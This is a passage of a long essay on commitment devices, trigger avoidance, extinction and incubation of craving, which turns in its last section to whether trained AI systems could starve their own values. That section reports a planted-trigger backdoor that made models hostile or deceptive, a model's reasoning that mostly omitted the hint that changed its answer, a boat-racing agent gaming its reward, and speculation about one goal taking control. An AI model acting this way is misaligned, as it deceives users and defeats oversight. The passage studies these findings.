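Smokers who accepted the contract had also been more likely to avoid places that made them want to smoke. Of these smokers, 66% said they did so, compared with 51% of those who turned the contract down. This difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Still, some people who quit under the contract may have both relied on it and avoided such places, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

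Researchers offered another group of smokers wallet-sized pictures of the harm smoking does, such as a blackened lung. More than 99% accepted one, and the researchers encouraged them to put it where they usually smoked. This is almost the opposite of starvation, since it adds a trigger for the concern about health instead of removing a trigger for the desire to smoke. The pictures had no reliable effect. A year later, 40% remembered the picture and knew where it was, but only 6% were using it to help them avoid smoking.

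### After the commitment ended

*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports that 32 months after the savings experiment began, the gain in savings at the bank had fallen from 81% to 33%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

They offered several explanations. Perhaps the account worked only when the bank prompted people to set a new goal, which it had stopped doing. Perhaps people eventually gave in to the wish to spend now, as they found ways back to their old habits. Some may have moved to a different kind of commitment, though their total savings at the bank showed no sign of this. Or the account may have led people to save more than they really wanted. But people who had received the offer were more likely than others to say they regretted spending and wished they saved more, which counts against this last explanation.

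The smaller balances are poor evidence about the wish to spend, because the researchers could see only balances, not withdrawals. If someone saved for a fiesta and spent the money on it as planned, her balance fell as much as if she had spent it on a whim. Locking an account also doesn't remove any of the many things that prompt people to spend.

The smoking experiment gives better evidence because it included a urine test at twelve months, which the bank announced only a day or two ahead. The deposits had been settled six months earlier, so nobody had money at stake. People who had received the offer were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, almost the same difference as at six months. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test.

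The advantage stayed the same size, but many of the people behind it changed.

| Result at six months | Passed at twelve months | Did not pass at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (29 people) | 14 | 15 |
| Failed (54 people) | 7 | 47 |

About half of those who had passed the first test (15 people) did not pass the second, but they had not necessarily relapsed. Some may never have quit, since the bank had scheduled the first test weeks ahead and a smoker could pass it by stopping for a few days. Others may have missed the second test, since the bank failed to test about a fifth of the signers in the largest round of the experiment.

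The lasting advantage suggests that something had changed in some of the smokers, since the money could no longer explain it. Their desire to smoke may have weakened. They may also have become better at resisting it, or kept away from smoky places. A urine test can't show which of these happened, because someone who craves a cigarette after every meal but refuses it gets the same result as someone who never thinks about smoking.

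Three years after the contract was first offered, the researchers interviewed three people who had passed the first test. One was a woman who worked in a go-go bar, surrounded by smoke and offers of free cigarettes. Fear of losing her savings had helped her resist while the contract lasted. She relapsed soon after reaching a year without smoking, and by the interview she was smoking about 20 cigarettes a day. She was thinking of quitting again, but said "there are so many temptations".

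Much like Ulysses tied to the mast, she had wanted cigarettes every night for months without smoking them. If this weakened her desire, it didn't weaken it enough.

Another woman had passed the test and still didn't smoke, but she had relapsed years earlier. In 1998 a kidney infection forced her to stop, and she didn't smoke for two years. Then one day, sitting idle after a meal, she realised that she wanted a cigarette, and she smoked for the next six years. Two years without smoking had not removed the desire, and she could hardly have avoided what triggered it.

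The third person, a man, also remained a non-smoker. He and the second woman thought they would eventually have quit without the contract. Three people's memories can't show how often a desire survives. Controlled research on relapse is better suited to that question.

### Why obey the earlier order?

Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up and later orders them to let him go. They obey the first order, and stories about precommitment usually treat this as the right choice. But if a person is made up of several values, the value behind the plan may simply have been the first to influence what the person did.

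Many theories avoid this problem by treating the planner as the real person. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) rejects the picture of a steady, rational self that a primitive process occasionally attacks. It accepts that different parts of the brain do different jobs but denies that this alone explains why people do what they don't want to do. Without the steady self, we can't assume that the woman's concern for her health should decide what happens to her love of candy.

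Bernheim and Rangel argue that if a cue makes an addict take a drug he would be better off refusing, he has made a mistake, and preventing it takes nothing from him that he has reason to want. This is convincing for a smoker who lights a cigarette and immediately regrets it, but less so for someone who is content to enjoy an occasional cigarette, because we could call that cigarette a mistake only if we already knew that his cold judgement was right.

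Schelling gave an example in which it is much harder to take sides. A pregnant woman asks her doctor not to give her an anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it, and then begs for it during labour. She was calm when she made the first request, but she didn't yet know what the pain was like. Being in a situation can distort a person's judgement, but it can also give them information they lacked when they made the plan. Schelling did not think any general rule could settle which request to honour.

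The planning value may also be the worse one. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* gives the example of a picture of a starving child triggering a desire to donate. A person who wanted to keep her money could avoid such pictures. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman observed similar behaviour in a 2017 experiment with charity collectors outside a supermarket. When the collectors asked people to give, donations rose sharply, but many shoppers went out of their way to use another door. If generosity weakens with disuse, these shoppers were weakening theirs in the same way that the woman was weakening her pull towards candy.

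Asked afterwards, Ulysses would presumably thank his crew, and the savers' regrets suggest that many would have welcomed more restraint. But such answers may not settle the matter, because the person giving them may no longer have the desire that the commitment opposed. If the woman's desire for candy has faded, she will approve of the detour, but she might equally have approved of the candy if her concern for her health had faded instead. Elster discussed a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished people who deliberately shape their desires from those whose desires adjust to what is available without their noticing. The woman could be either, depending on whether she took the other street to change what she wants or only to avoid buying candy that evening.

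In the savings experiment, the commitment sometimes bound someone other than the saver. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010), in *Female Empowerment*, found that the offer of an account gave married women more say in household decisions but had no such effect for married men. One saver said she always fought with her husband about not being able to withdraw money in an emergency. A wife who locks up her savings may be protecting them from her husband as well as from her own impulses. Her husband can at least argue with her, but a desire that is inactive when she makes the decision can't influence it.

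A commitment that ends on a fixed date lets the restricted desire influence the decision again. After a year, 110 of the savings accounts with a chosen date had reached it, and their owners could withdraw the money, but in 109 cases they left it in. This looks like approval, but half of all the accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, so many owners may not have bothered to collect two dollars. The woman's detour has no end date. If she keeps taking the other street, she may never again stand in front of the candy and decide whether she still wants to avoid it.

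## Whether a desire fades when its triggers are avoided

After a year of detours, the woman's pull towards candy might be weaker, unchanged or even stronger. The calculation for her walk home included a decay term, which assumed that the pull would weaken. Testing that assumption requires keeping a person or an animal away from a trigger for a long time and then bringing the trigger back. Researchers have often done this with rats and occasionally with people. The best-known human case involves soldiers returning home.

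### Soldiers who left heroin behind

In 1971, while the United States was withdrawing 200,000 troops from Vietnam, two congressmen returned from a visit there and claimed that 10–15% of the servicemen were addicted to heroin. The government feared that these men would overwhelm clinics and turn to crime. Jerome Jaffe, President Nixon's new adviser on drugs, had the military test servicemen's urine before they went home, and anyone who tested positive had to stay for two weeks of detoxification. Jaffe also asked the epidemiologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

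Robins and her colleagues drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home that September, and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive for opiates. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine from 92%. The urine tests generally confirmed what the men told them. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) gives these results for the random sample.

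| | Share of all the men |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had symptoms of dependence there | about 20% |
| Used any heroin after returning | 10% |
| Used it more than weekly for over a month after returning | 2% |
| Became addicted again after returning | just under 1% |

The last figure includes men who were never addicted, so it is not a relapse rate, though it is often quoted as one. In 1993, Robins put the rate among those who had been addicted in Vietnam at 5% in the first year and 12% within three years. This is still far lower than in studies of heroin addicts treated in the United States, where more than 90% used heroin again within a year. Part of the gap arises because those studies counted any heroin use, while Robins's rates count only renewed addiction. About half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin at least once after returning home.

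One explanation is that the men had left their triggers behind. At home they no longer had the barracks, the friends passing round cigarettes, or the long evenings. The Army moved them all, whether or not they wanted to give up heroin, so their low rate of relapse can't simply mean that the most determined men had removed themselves from temptation.

But other things also changed when the men came home. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90% pure and cost about $6 a day, so men could smoke or sniff it, and only 9% of users injected. In the United States, it was less than 10% pure and cost $20 a bag, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it. Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived, but they stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved. A man who turns down heroin for these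 reasons may still want it as much as he did before.

The men's use of other drugs helps to separate these explanations. They kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as before, although they had left behind Vietnam's triggers for those drugs too. Hall and Weier take this as a sign that price, availability and disapproval were the main reasons their heroin use fell. Cannabis was easy to find at home and most young adults had tried it, so the men would also have encountered plenty of new triggers for it there.

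Going home also removed much of the men's reason for using heroin, along with the trigger. They told Robins that they took it to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep, generally when they were behind the lines or on leave. But *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* (1979) reports that veterans who later applied for treatment usually said they had used it to relieve the fear and tension of war. Some men may have satisfied the same wish with alcohol, which had been harder to get in Vietnam. According to Hall and Weier, over a third of the veterans had serious drinking problems three years later, and the former heroin users were especially likely to have them.

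Most users in Vietnam had taken heroin for less than a year, and few had used it daily. Men who had taken opiates before the war or had injected while there were the most likely to use heroin again. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients.

The expression of the desire fell sharply, and its relative influence probably fell too, because the men now also had to consider heroin's high price and their families' disapproval. Robins couldn't measure the desire's stored strength. Many men tried heroin again without becoming addicted, which suggests that the pull was no longer overwhelming, but they were using weak, expensive heroin in their home towns. A proper test would have required sending them back to the barracks and giving them access to pure heroin at $6 a day.

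### Meeting the trigger without the reward

Researchers can run that sort of test on animals. If a tone regularly comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it hears the tone. If the tone then keeps sounding without food, the rat gradually stops responding. Psychologists call both this procedure and its result extinction.

An influential theory from 1972, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats extinction as learning in reverse. In a simple form, the strength V of the link between tone and food changes at each trial by

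change in V = k(r − V)

where r is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't, and k is a learning rate. The term in brackets works like the advantage in reinforcement learning, since it measures how far the outcome differed from what the animal expected. If V is 1 and k is 0.2, the first tone without food lowers V to 0.8, the second lowers it to 0.64, and after ten it is about 0.11.

The rule applies only on trials when the tone sounds. A rat that never hears the tone never finds out that the food has stopped, so V stays at 1. For the same reason, the woman's detour prevents the extinction of her pull towards candy. To extinguish it, she would have to stand in the store and leave with nothing, repeatedly. The model of addiction leaves out this difference, because in it a smoker's level falls as fast at home as in a bar where he doesn't smoke.

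The rule is correct that extinction requires exposure to the trigger, but wrong about the effect of extinction. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, it is widely accepted that extinction doesn't erase what the animal first learned. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Mark Bouton, who showed how easily an extinguished response returns.

*SSCC TD* describes the design of an experiment by Bouton and Charles Peck in which rats heard a tone followed by food 40 times in box A. They then had extinction training, in which they heard the tone 28 times without food, one group in box A and the other in box B. When both groups heard the tone in box A again, the rats that had stopped responding in box B started again, an effect called renewal. *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* explains that the response can also return when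 learning, extinction and testing each happen in a different place, or when learning and extinction happen in one place and testing in another. The last case is the most surprising, because the animal has had neither food nor extinction training in the place where it is tested.

Some of the response also comes back if the experimenter waits after extinction before sounding the tone again, which is called spontaneous recovery. Bouton interpreted this as another kind of renewal, in which the passing of time changes the context. Giving the animal some food without the tone can also revive its response to the tone. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes reports of renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with rewards as well as punishments.

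Bouton's explanation is that extinction adds a second memory, which competes with the first and depends more on where and when the animal formed it. The animal's behavior depends on the pull of the first memory minus the restraint of the second, which is how the explanation accounts for both effects.

| | Pull | Restraint | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extinction | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Just after extinction, in the same place | 10 | 9 | 1 |
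| Just after extinction, back in the original place | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| A month after extinction, in the same place | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A month of avoidance, no extinction | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the fourth row, the restraint has decayed with disuse, rather than the desire. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* develops a model in which spontaneous recovery happens because inhibition decays. The model predicts that less fear will return if the test takes place somewhere other than where extinction did, though nobody had tested this. The restraint doesn't vanish completely. In a 2002 experiment by Gregory Quirk, rats' extinguished fear of a tone had fully recovered after about ten days, but it took fewer tones to extinguish the second time.

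This complicates the idea that avoiding a trigger weakens whatever goes unused. Suppose the woman walks past the store for a month without buying anything, then takes the other street for a year. At the end of the year, the store's pull on her may be intact, and she may be less practiced at refusing it.

The last row of the table is closest to her actual detour, and a few experiments support it. During the Second World War, B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer bombs by pecking at pictures of targets. He later reported that even after six years of inactivity, a bird would immediately peck at the right target. In a 2004 study by Greg Gale and colleagues, rats still feared a tone 16 months, or most of their adult lives, after it had last come with a shock. Both results show that a learned response can survive a very long time without its trigger, though neither concerns a desire for something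 pleasant.

Extinction lowers a desire's expression and relative influence, at least in the place where the extinction happened, but leaves most of its stored strength intact. Avoidance alone had even less effect in these experiments, and the response returned once the trigger came back.

### Desires that grow in the meantime

Some desires get stronger when their triggers are avoided. In the 1980s, the psychiatrists Frank Gawin and Herbert Kleber suggested that people who stop taking cocaine become more sensitive to reminders of it over the following weeks. Grimm, Hope and colleagues tested this idea on rats in *Incubation of cocaine craving after withdrawal* (2001).

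Each rat lived in a chamber with a lever that the experimenters could withdraw. For ten days, the rats had two three-hour sessions a day in which pressing the lever gave them an injection of cocaine, along with a tone and a light. They took about 55 injections a day. For the next 1 to 60 days, depending on the group, the lever stayed out of reach and the light that had marked each session stayed off. When the lever returned, pressing it no longer produced cocaine, so the number of presses measured how hard the rats would look for the drug.

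Rats pressed least after one day and most after 60, both in this test and in a second one where pressing brought back the tone and light that used to come with each injection. Researchers call this increase incubation of craving. If the woman's desire followed the same pattern, it would grow for the first two months, and the decay term in her arithmetic would need the opposite sign for that period.

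The growth in craving is long-lasting but not permanent, according to *Incubation of cocaine craving after withdrawal* (2004), a review that shares the experiment's main title. In *Discriminative stimuli are sufficient for incubation of cocaine craving* (2019), Madangopal, Tunstall and colleagues followed rats for longer. One light signaled that the lever would deliver cocaine, and another signaled that it wouldn't. The rats' response to the first light was strongest after 60 days without cocaine, still detectable after 300, and gone after 400. An injection of cocaine then revived the response, but only when the first light came on. The rats had therefore kept what they had learned through more than a year without the drug, even though they had stopped acting on it.

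A second group worked for tasty food pellets. Their response moved in the opposite direction, falling steadily from its peak on the first day until, by day 120, they treated the two lights alike. The argument about candy depends on this kind of fading, but it is unclear how much the response to food would have faded through disuse alone. Madangopal and colleagues tested the same rats each time, in two-hour sessions where the light that had signalled food came on 30 times without any food. By day 120 the rats had already been through three of these sessions, which amount to extinction training. The 2001 experiment avoided this problem by using a new group of rats for each delay.

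Sugar has also produced the opposite result. In *Brief Exposure to Novel or Enriched Environments Reduces Sucrose Cue-Reactivity and Consumption* (Grimm, Weber and colleagues, 2013), rats that lived alone in ordinary cages pressed a lever more for a signal of sugar water after 30 days without it than after one. But rats that spent the night before the test in a large cage with toys and shelters pressed much less, whether or not they had company. Rats that spent that night there before the first test behaved like the others a month later, so the better surroundings had reduced the pressing temporarily without lastingly weakening the desire. This may also explain why soldiers who came home to their families stopped using heroin.

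Incubation also seems to depend on how much of the drug the animal used to take. *Inefficacy of N-acetylcysteine in mitigating cue-induced amphetamine-seeking* reports no growth in drug-seeking over two weeks in rats that had taken amphetamine for only two hours a day, and notes that the strongest effects follow sessions of six to nine hours. A woman who buys a bag of candy on the way home is probably more like the rats with short sessions. Her desire for candy may not grow while she avoids the store, but it won't necessarily shrink.

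In most of this research, the experimenters keep the drug and its signals away from the rats. *Role of ventral subiculum neuronal ensembles in incubation of oxycodone craving* describes rats that could still reach the lever that delivered oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, but only by crossing an electrified barrier, so they gave it up. They too looked for the drug more after 15 and 30 days of abstinence than after one. Craving can therefore grow without distance from the setting, even when the behaviour is deterred. The two kinds of abstinence may still work differently in the brain, according to *Neurobiology of the incubation of drug craving* (2024), a review of research since 2011.

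Wunsch, Mount and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Affective States Are Not Detected in Rats Following an Intravenous Self‐Administration*, tested whether rats seek oxycodone because they are miserable and want relief. After 40 days, the rats looked for the drug more than they had on the first day, but they seemed no more anxious or depressed than rats that had received only salt water. The light that signaled the drug may have become more attractive. Rats will sometimes work just to switch on a light, but the salt-water rats' interest in it didn't reliably increase, which suggests that a general interest in lights doesn't explain the change.

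### What abstinent people report

Incubation is harder to study in people, because they can't be kept in a chamber for 60 days. Parvaz, Moeller and Goldstein (2016), in *Incubation of Cue-Induced Craving in Adults Addicted to Cocaine Measured by Electroencephalography*, compared 76 people who had last used cocaine between about two days and a year earlier. The researchers asked them about their craving in general, then showed them pictures of cocaine and of people using it while recording a brain signal that reflects how strongly something holds a person's attention. Afterwards, participants rated how much each picture made them want cocaine. The last two columns of the table give the response to cocaine pictures minus the response to neutral ones.

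| Time since last use | People | General craving | Wanting cocaine after the pictures | Brain response (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 19 | 26.1 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 1 week | 20 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| 1 month | 15 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 6 months | 12 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| 1 year | 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.27 |

Craving fell steadily the longer people stayed off cocaine, whether or not they had just seen pictures of it. The brain response to the pictures rose, stayed high between one and six months, and was low again at a year. Parvaz and colleagues suggest that people may be most at risk of relapse during those months and least aware of it. But the study compared different people at each stage, and the ten who had stayed off cocaine for a year may have been less drawn to it from the start. The brain response also measures attention, and a person can stare at a picture of cocaine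 out of dread rather than desire.

With other drugs, too, general craving and craving in response to a trigger can change differently. *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers* found that general craving declined with time, while reported craving in response to drug cues grew for three months and had fallen by six. That study also compared different people at different lengths of abstinence. *Incubation of cue-induced cigarette craving during abstinence in human smokers* (Bedi, Preston and colleagues, 2011) had a stronger design because it randomly assigned smokers to abstain for 7, 14 or 35 days and used biochemical tests to check that they did. Craving in response to smoking cues increased with the length of abstinence.

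For opioids, the evidence from animals and people conflicts. *Opioid craving does not incubate over time in inpatient or outpatient treatment* (2024) reviewed 44 animal studies and 20 clinical studies. Of the animal studies, 31 found that opioid seeking grew with abstinence, but none of the clinical studies found that craving did. Wunsch and colleagues say that incubation has been demonstrated in people for cocaine, methamphetamine, nicotine and alcohol but remains controversial for opioids. So there is little reason to think that the soldiers' desire for heroin was growing at home. The clinical results don't show that it would have disappeared, either, because a patient can report little craving in a clinic and a great deal in front of an old dealer.

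General craving is closer to a desire's expression, since it concerns how often the desire comes up in ordinary life, and it reliably fell in these studies. The reaction to a cue is a better guide to the desire's stored strength, and for several drugs it rose for weeks or months before it fell. So if the woman on her detour judged her desire for candy by how seldom she thought about it, she could easily conclude that it had gone when it had not.

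A desire's influence relative to other desires may also change during abstinence. *The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction* reports that brain responses in methamphetamine users who had abstained for 10 to 15 months, compared with those who had abstained for up to three months, suggested a shift in what mattered to them, away from the drug and towards sex.

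### Fears that people never test

Avoiding a trigger does not seem to be enough to weaken the response to it. A man with a phobia of spiders may keep out of cellars for twenty years and still be afraid of spiders. In 1972, Stewart Agras and colleagues reported on 30 people with untreated phobias whom they had followed for five years. All the children and teenagers improved, but fewer than half of the adults did.

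The man's avoidance keeps his fear from fading, because he never finds out that the spider does nothing to him. Peter Lovibond and colleagues reproduced this in the laboratory in *Safety Behaviours Preserve Threat Beliefs* (2009). Volunteers learned that a certain colour came before an electric shock, and that pressing a button would cancel it. The experimenters then switched off the shocks. Volunteers who still had the button kept pressing it, and when they lost it they expected a shock almost as strongly as before. Those who had faced the colour without the button had learned that the colour was now harmless. Both groups saw the colour equally often, so for a fear to weaken, people have to see the trigger and also discover that the bad outcome doesn't follow.

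Treatment therefore reverses the avoidance. In exposure therapy, the man would look at a spider from across the room, then come closer, and perhaps end by letting it walk over his hand. In 1989, the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst described 20 patients treated for specific phobias in a single session, which lasted about two hours on average. Four years later, 90% were much improved or fully recovered, though the study had no untreated group. In 2008, Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues reviewed 33 randomised trials and found that exposure worked better than no treatment, placebo treatments and other kinds of therapy.

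If exposure therapy works as extinction does in rats, it mainly changes the fear's relative influence. Jayson Mystkowski and colleagues treated people who feared spiders and tested them again two weeks later. More of the fear came back in people who were tested somewhere other than where they had been treated. Therapists now often vary the settings and the spiders for this reason.

Phobias are strong evidence that avoidance doesn't reliably weaken a response, but they differ from a liking for candy in two ways. The man's avoidance may itself strengthen his fear, because he feels relief each time he backs away from the cellar door, and that relief rewards backing away. The woman's detour doesn't strengthen her desire for candy. He is also unlikely to forget about spiders between encounters, since he checks his shoes and looks into the corners of hotel rooms. His fear is therefore often active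 even when no spider is present, and its expression hasn't really fallen, because it still determines where he goes.

### Habits after a move

The best evidence that new surroundings can free a person from an old pattern concerns habits. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt followed students who were transferring to a new university. Their habits of exercising, reading a newspaper and watching television survived the move only if the circumstances in which they did these things stayed similar. When the circumstances changed, some of the students' behaviour began to depend on their current intentions.

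Moving house can have a similar effect. In 2008, Bas Verplanken and colleagues found that university employees who cared about the environment drove to work less if they had recently moved than employees who cared as much but hadn't moved. In a later field experiment, Verplanken and Deborah Roy encouraged 800 people to adopt greener habits at home. The encouragement worked better on people who had recently moved. This advantage seemed to last for about three months after a move, presumably because people had formed new habits by then.

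In all of these studies, a change of context made people act less out of habit and more on their intentions, which is roughly what the woman's health value needs. But the change doesn't favour any particular intention, so a student who meant to watch more television after the move would have been just as free to do so.

A desire's stored strength is harder to judge. Ian Walker, Gregory Thomas and Verplanken asked staff about their commuting before and after their organisation moved offices (*Old Habits Die Hard*, 2015). Over the weeks after the move, the old way of travelling came to feel less automatic and the new one more so, but some of the old habit remained. This is one of the few signs in people that a learned response weakens when its context disappears. But the staff were rating their own habits, and they were also practising a competing one every working day, which may have weakened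 the old habit more than the change of context did.

A habit is also not quite a desire. David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate much less of it. A habit of eating something without liking it has little to sustain it outside its usual setting, whereas someone who loves popcorn would still want it in the meeting room.

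None of the studies of moving tested what happens when people go back to their old homes or offices. When Bouton's rats went back to box A, their old response returned, even though they had since learned that it no longer worked. A commuter who moved back to an old address would have made a different journey while away, but would not have learned that the old one no longer worked.

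## Whether trained AI systems could do this

Putting people back into a situation they have left can change the very desire that researchers want to measure. Neural networks are easier to test, because researchers can copy a network, put the copy into an old situation and delete it afterwards. For the argument about the candy store to apply to a machine, four things have to be true:

1. The machine has several values, and at least one of them acts only in some situations.
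2. Another value shapes its plans across many situations, and the machine can foresee which situations will trigger the first value.
3. It has some control over which situations it meets.
4. Training changes it according to what happens in those situations.

As in the woman's case, the first three are enough to lower the avoided value's expression but not its stored strength.

### Goals that depend on the situation

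The best-known evidence for context-dependent goals comes from a small network that solves mazes. In work published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network often went to the corner anyway.

In 2023, a group that included Turner published *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a study of the network's internal workings. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and it was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to where the two routes split. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activity at one spot in one of these channels, the group could often steer the network towards a different part of the maze. When they subtracted the cheese's effect on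 the network's internal activity, it behaved much as if there were no cheese.

Turner thought that the group had found shards. The network did have two goals with different triggers, and the group could alter one without removing the other. But the network was small, its world was simple, and the cheese goal was spread redundantly over many channels, which makes it quite different from a separate part that could weaken on its own. Heading for the corner took the network away from the cheese and so weakened the cheese's influence on it, but nothing suggests that the network headed there for that reason.

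In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. When the phrase was present, the models also gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which they rarely did without it. The experiment shows that a network can hold a context-triggered value, but not how often ordinary training creates one, because the researchers planted the trigger.

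### Planning and self-prediction

Networks can also learn to plan from reward alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in planning procedure. They could tell from the network's internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and editing that activity changed its route.

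Planning around boxes is easier than planning around one's own impulses. The woman avoids the candy store because she can predict that she would buy candy there, and a machine would need similar knowledge of itself. Betley and colleagues tested language models for such self-knowledge in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. Other models had a tendency that appeared only after a trigger. They could sometimes report having such a tendency, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. This is a serious gap for the argument, since a machine can't plan around a trigger it can't identify, though it might still learn from experience which situations go badly.

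Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so they seem to have the planner that the argument assumes. Suppose a model has a habit of rewriting any untidy code it sees, and a user asks it to fix one bug quickly. The model could write that opening an old file would lead it to spend an hour tidying, and then fix the bug without opening the file. Its aim of finishing the job would have kept it away from a trigger for its tidying habit, much as wanting a degree kept the student away from her games console.

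In Pope and Turner's story, planning grows out of particular values as reward strengthens them, but a language model learns much of its planning from human text before it receives any reward. This ability isn't tied to any one value, so the model could also use it to serve its habit of tidying code, for instance by giving reasons why the old file needs attention first. A value has the advantage when it is active while the model writes the plan. The aim of doing what the user asked is usually active then, because the request stays in the model's context throughout the task. However, the user supplies that aim afresh each time, so it depends less on past reinforcement than the woman's concern for her health does.

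Writing about the untidy file in a plan may also trigger the habit of tidying, just as thinking about the store may trigger the woman's wish for candy. And the written plan may not determine what the model does. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A model could therefore avoid a trigger without writing about it, or write a sensible plan that had little effect on what it did.

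Participants in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* disagreed less about whether models plan than about what would follow if they do. The person who opened the discussion had long expected a more agentic shard to seize control eventually, and had considered this a criticism of shard theory. After noticing that LawrenceC lists this takeover among the theory's own claims, they wondered whether the theory was meant to describe only the period before it. Another participant thought more intelligent systems might settle on one goal, the winner of a complex competition. Neither participant explained how one shard or goal would win. It might starve the others by choosing the agent's situations, but direct contests or a merger could produce the same outcome.

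### Learners that shape their own experience

An agent that learns on-policy learns from what happens as it follows its current policy, so its choices partly determine its training data. Those choices can close off other options even when the agent has no foresight. OpenAI found this in 2016 with a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent discovered a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Each rewarded circle made the next more likely, so the agent had less and less chance to learn about the rest of the course.

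Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a commercial example in 2025. Its Tab model suggests edits as programmers type, and the company repeatedly retrained it on whether they accepted them. In the company's illustration, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for making no suggestion, so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a larger share of them. When the model makes no suggestion, programmers can't judge what it would have suggested. If it stopped making suggestions in one programming language because its early ones were poor, it might never be rewarded for the better ones it could now make.

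In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike asked whether a learner would change its own future inputs to improve its performance, even when its designers had given it the objective of maximizing only immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays with its own future self. Defecting always earns more now but lowers the reward at the next step. A learner that counts only immediate reward should therefore defect every time, and simple learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Learners that cooperated had improved their own circumstances, so they had often earned more when the loop compared them, and it copied them. Some populations learned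 to cooperate even though no individual learner had any reason to.

The same thing happened in a simulated recommendation service, where what users saw changed their interests and how likely they were to return. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks better, partly because it changed the users more. The remedy was to swap the learners' environments from time to time, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

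These experiments show that a learner can come to shape its own data, but it did so because this improved its score. The woman's detour requires one value to shape the data at the expense of another, perhaps even when the score would be higher without the detour.

### Who chooses the situations

In ordinary training, developers choose most of the situations a language model encounters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. The developers curated the tasks, which covered software engineering, mathematics, web search, office work and other areas, and the model could not choose to avoid a subject such as mathematics. Similarly, OpenAI tested a training mixture that was mostly standard reinforcement learning data, with a small share aimed at traits the company wanted to encourage.

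Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model this arrangement mathematically in *Training for Alignment*. A trainer chooses the states in which to train an agent and what the agent must do there. The agent follows its training in those states, but it also adjusts its general bias, which then determines what it does everywhere else. In most versions of the model, the trainer does best to overcorrect, demanding more in the trained states than it wants there, and to choose states partly for how well training in them generalizes. If the trainer can cover only a few states, it loses little by choosing the ones that matter most, though it should still overcorrect.

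In an arrangement like this, the agent can't choose its situations, but a developer could accidentally stop reinforcing one of its values. If a company stopped training a model on customer complaints, and only complaints triggered the model's patience, that patience would get no further reinforcement, whatever the model's other values were.

The model can have a small, indirect influence on the task list. Some developers drop tasks on which all of a model's attempts succeed or all of them fail, because comparing those attempts teaches the model nothing. ByteDance's DAPO, a training method from 2025, does this automatically. The remaining tasks depend on what the model can already do, but they are selected by difficulty, so this would affect a value only if the situations that trigger it came up mostly in very easy or very hard tasks.

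Long agentic episodes give the model much more control over the situations it meets. A developer may assign the job of repairing a program, but the model decides which files to open, which websites to read, whether to run the tests and what to hand to another agent. Two models with the same list of jobs could therefore meet quite different situations. Training often compares several attempts at one job and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt avoids an untidy file, the comparison provides no information about how the model should handle one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found the extreme case in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where a trait that no action displayed could neither rise nor fall, even if it would have correlated with reward.

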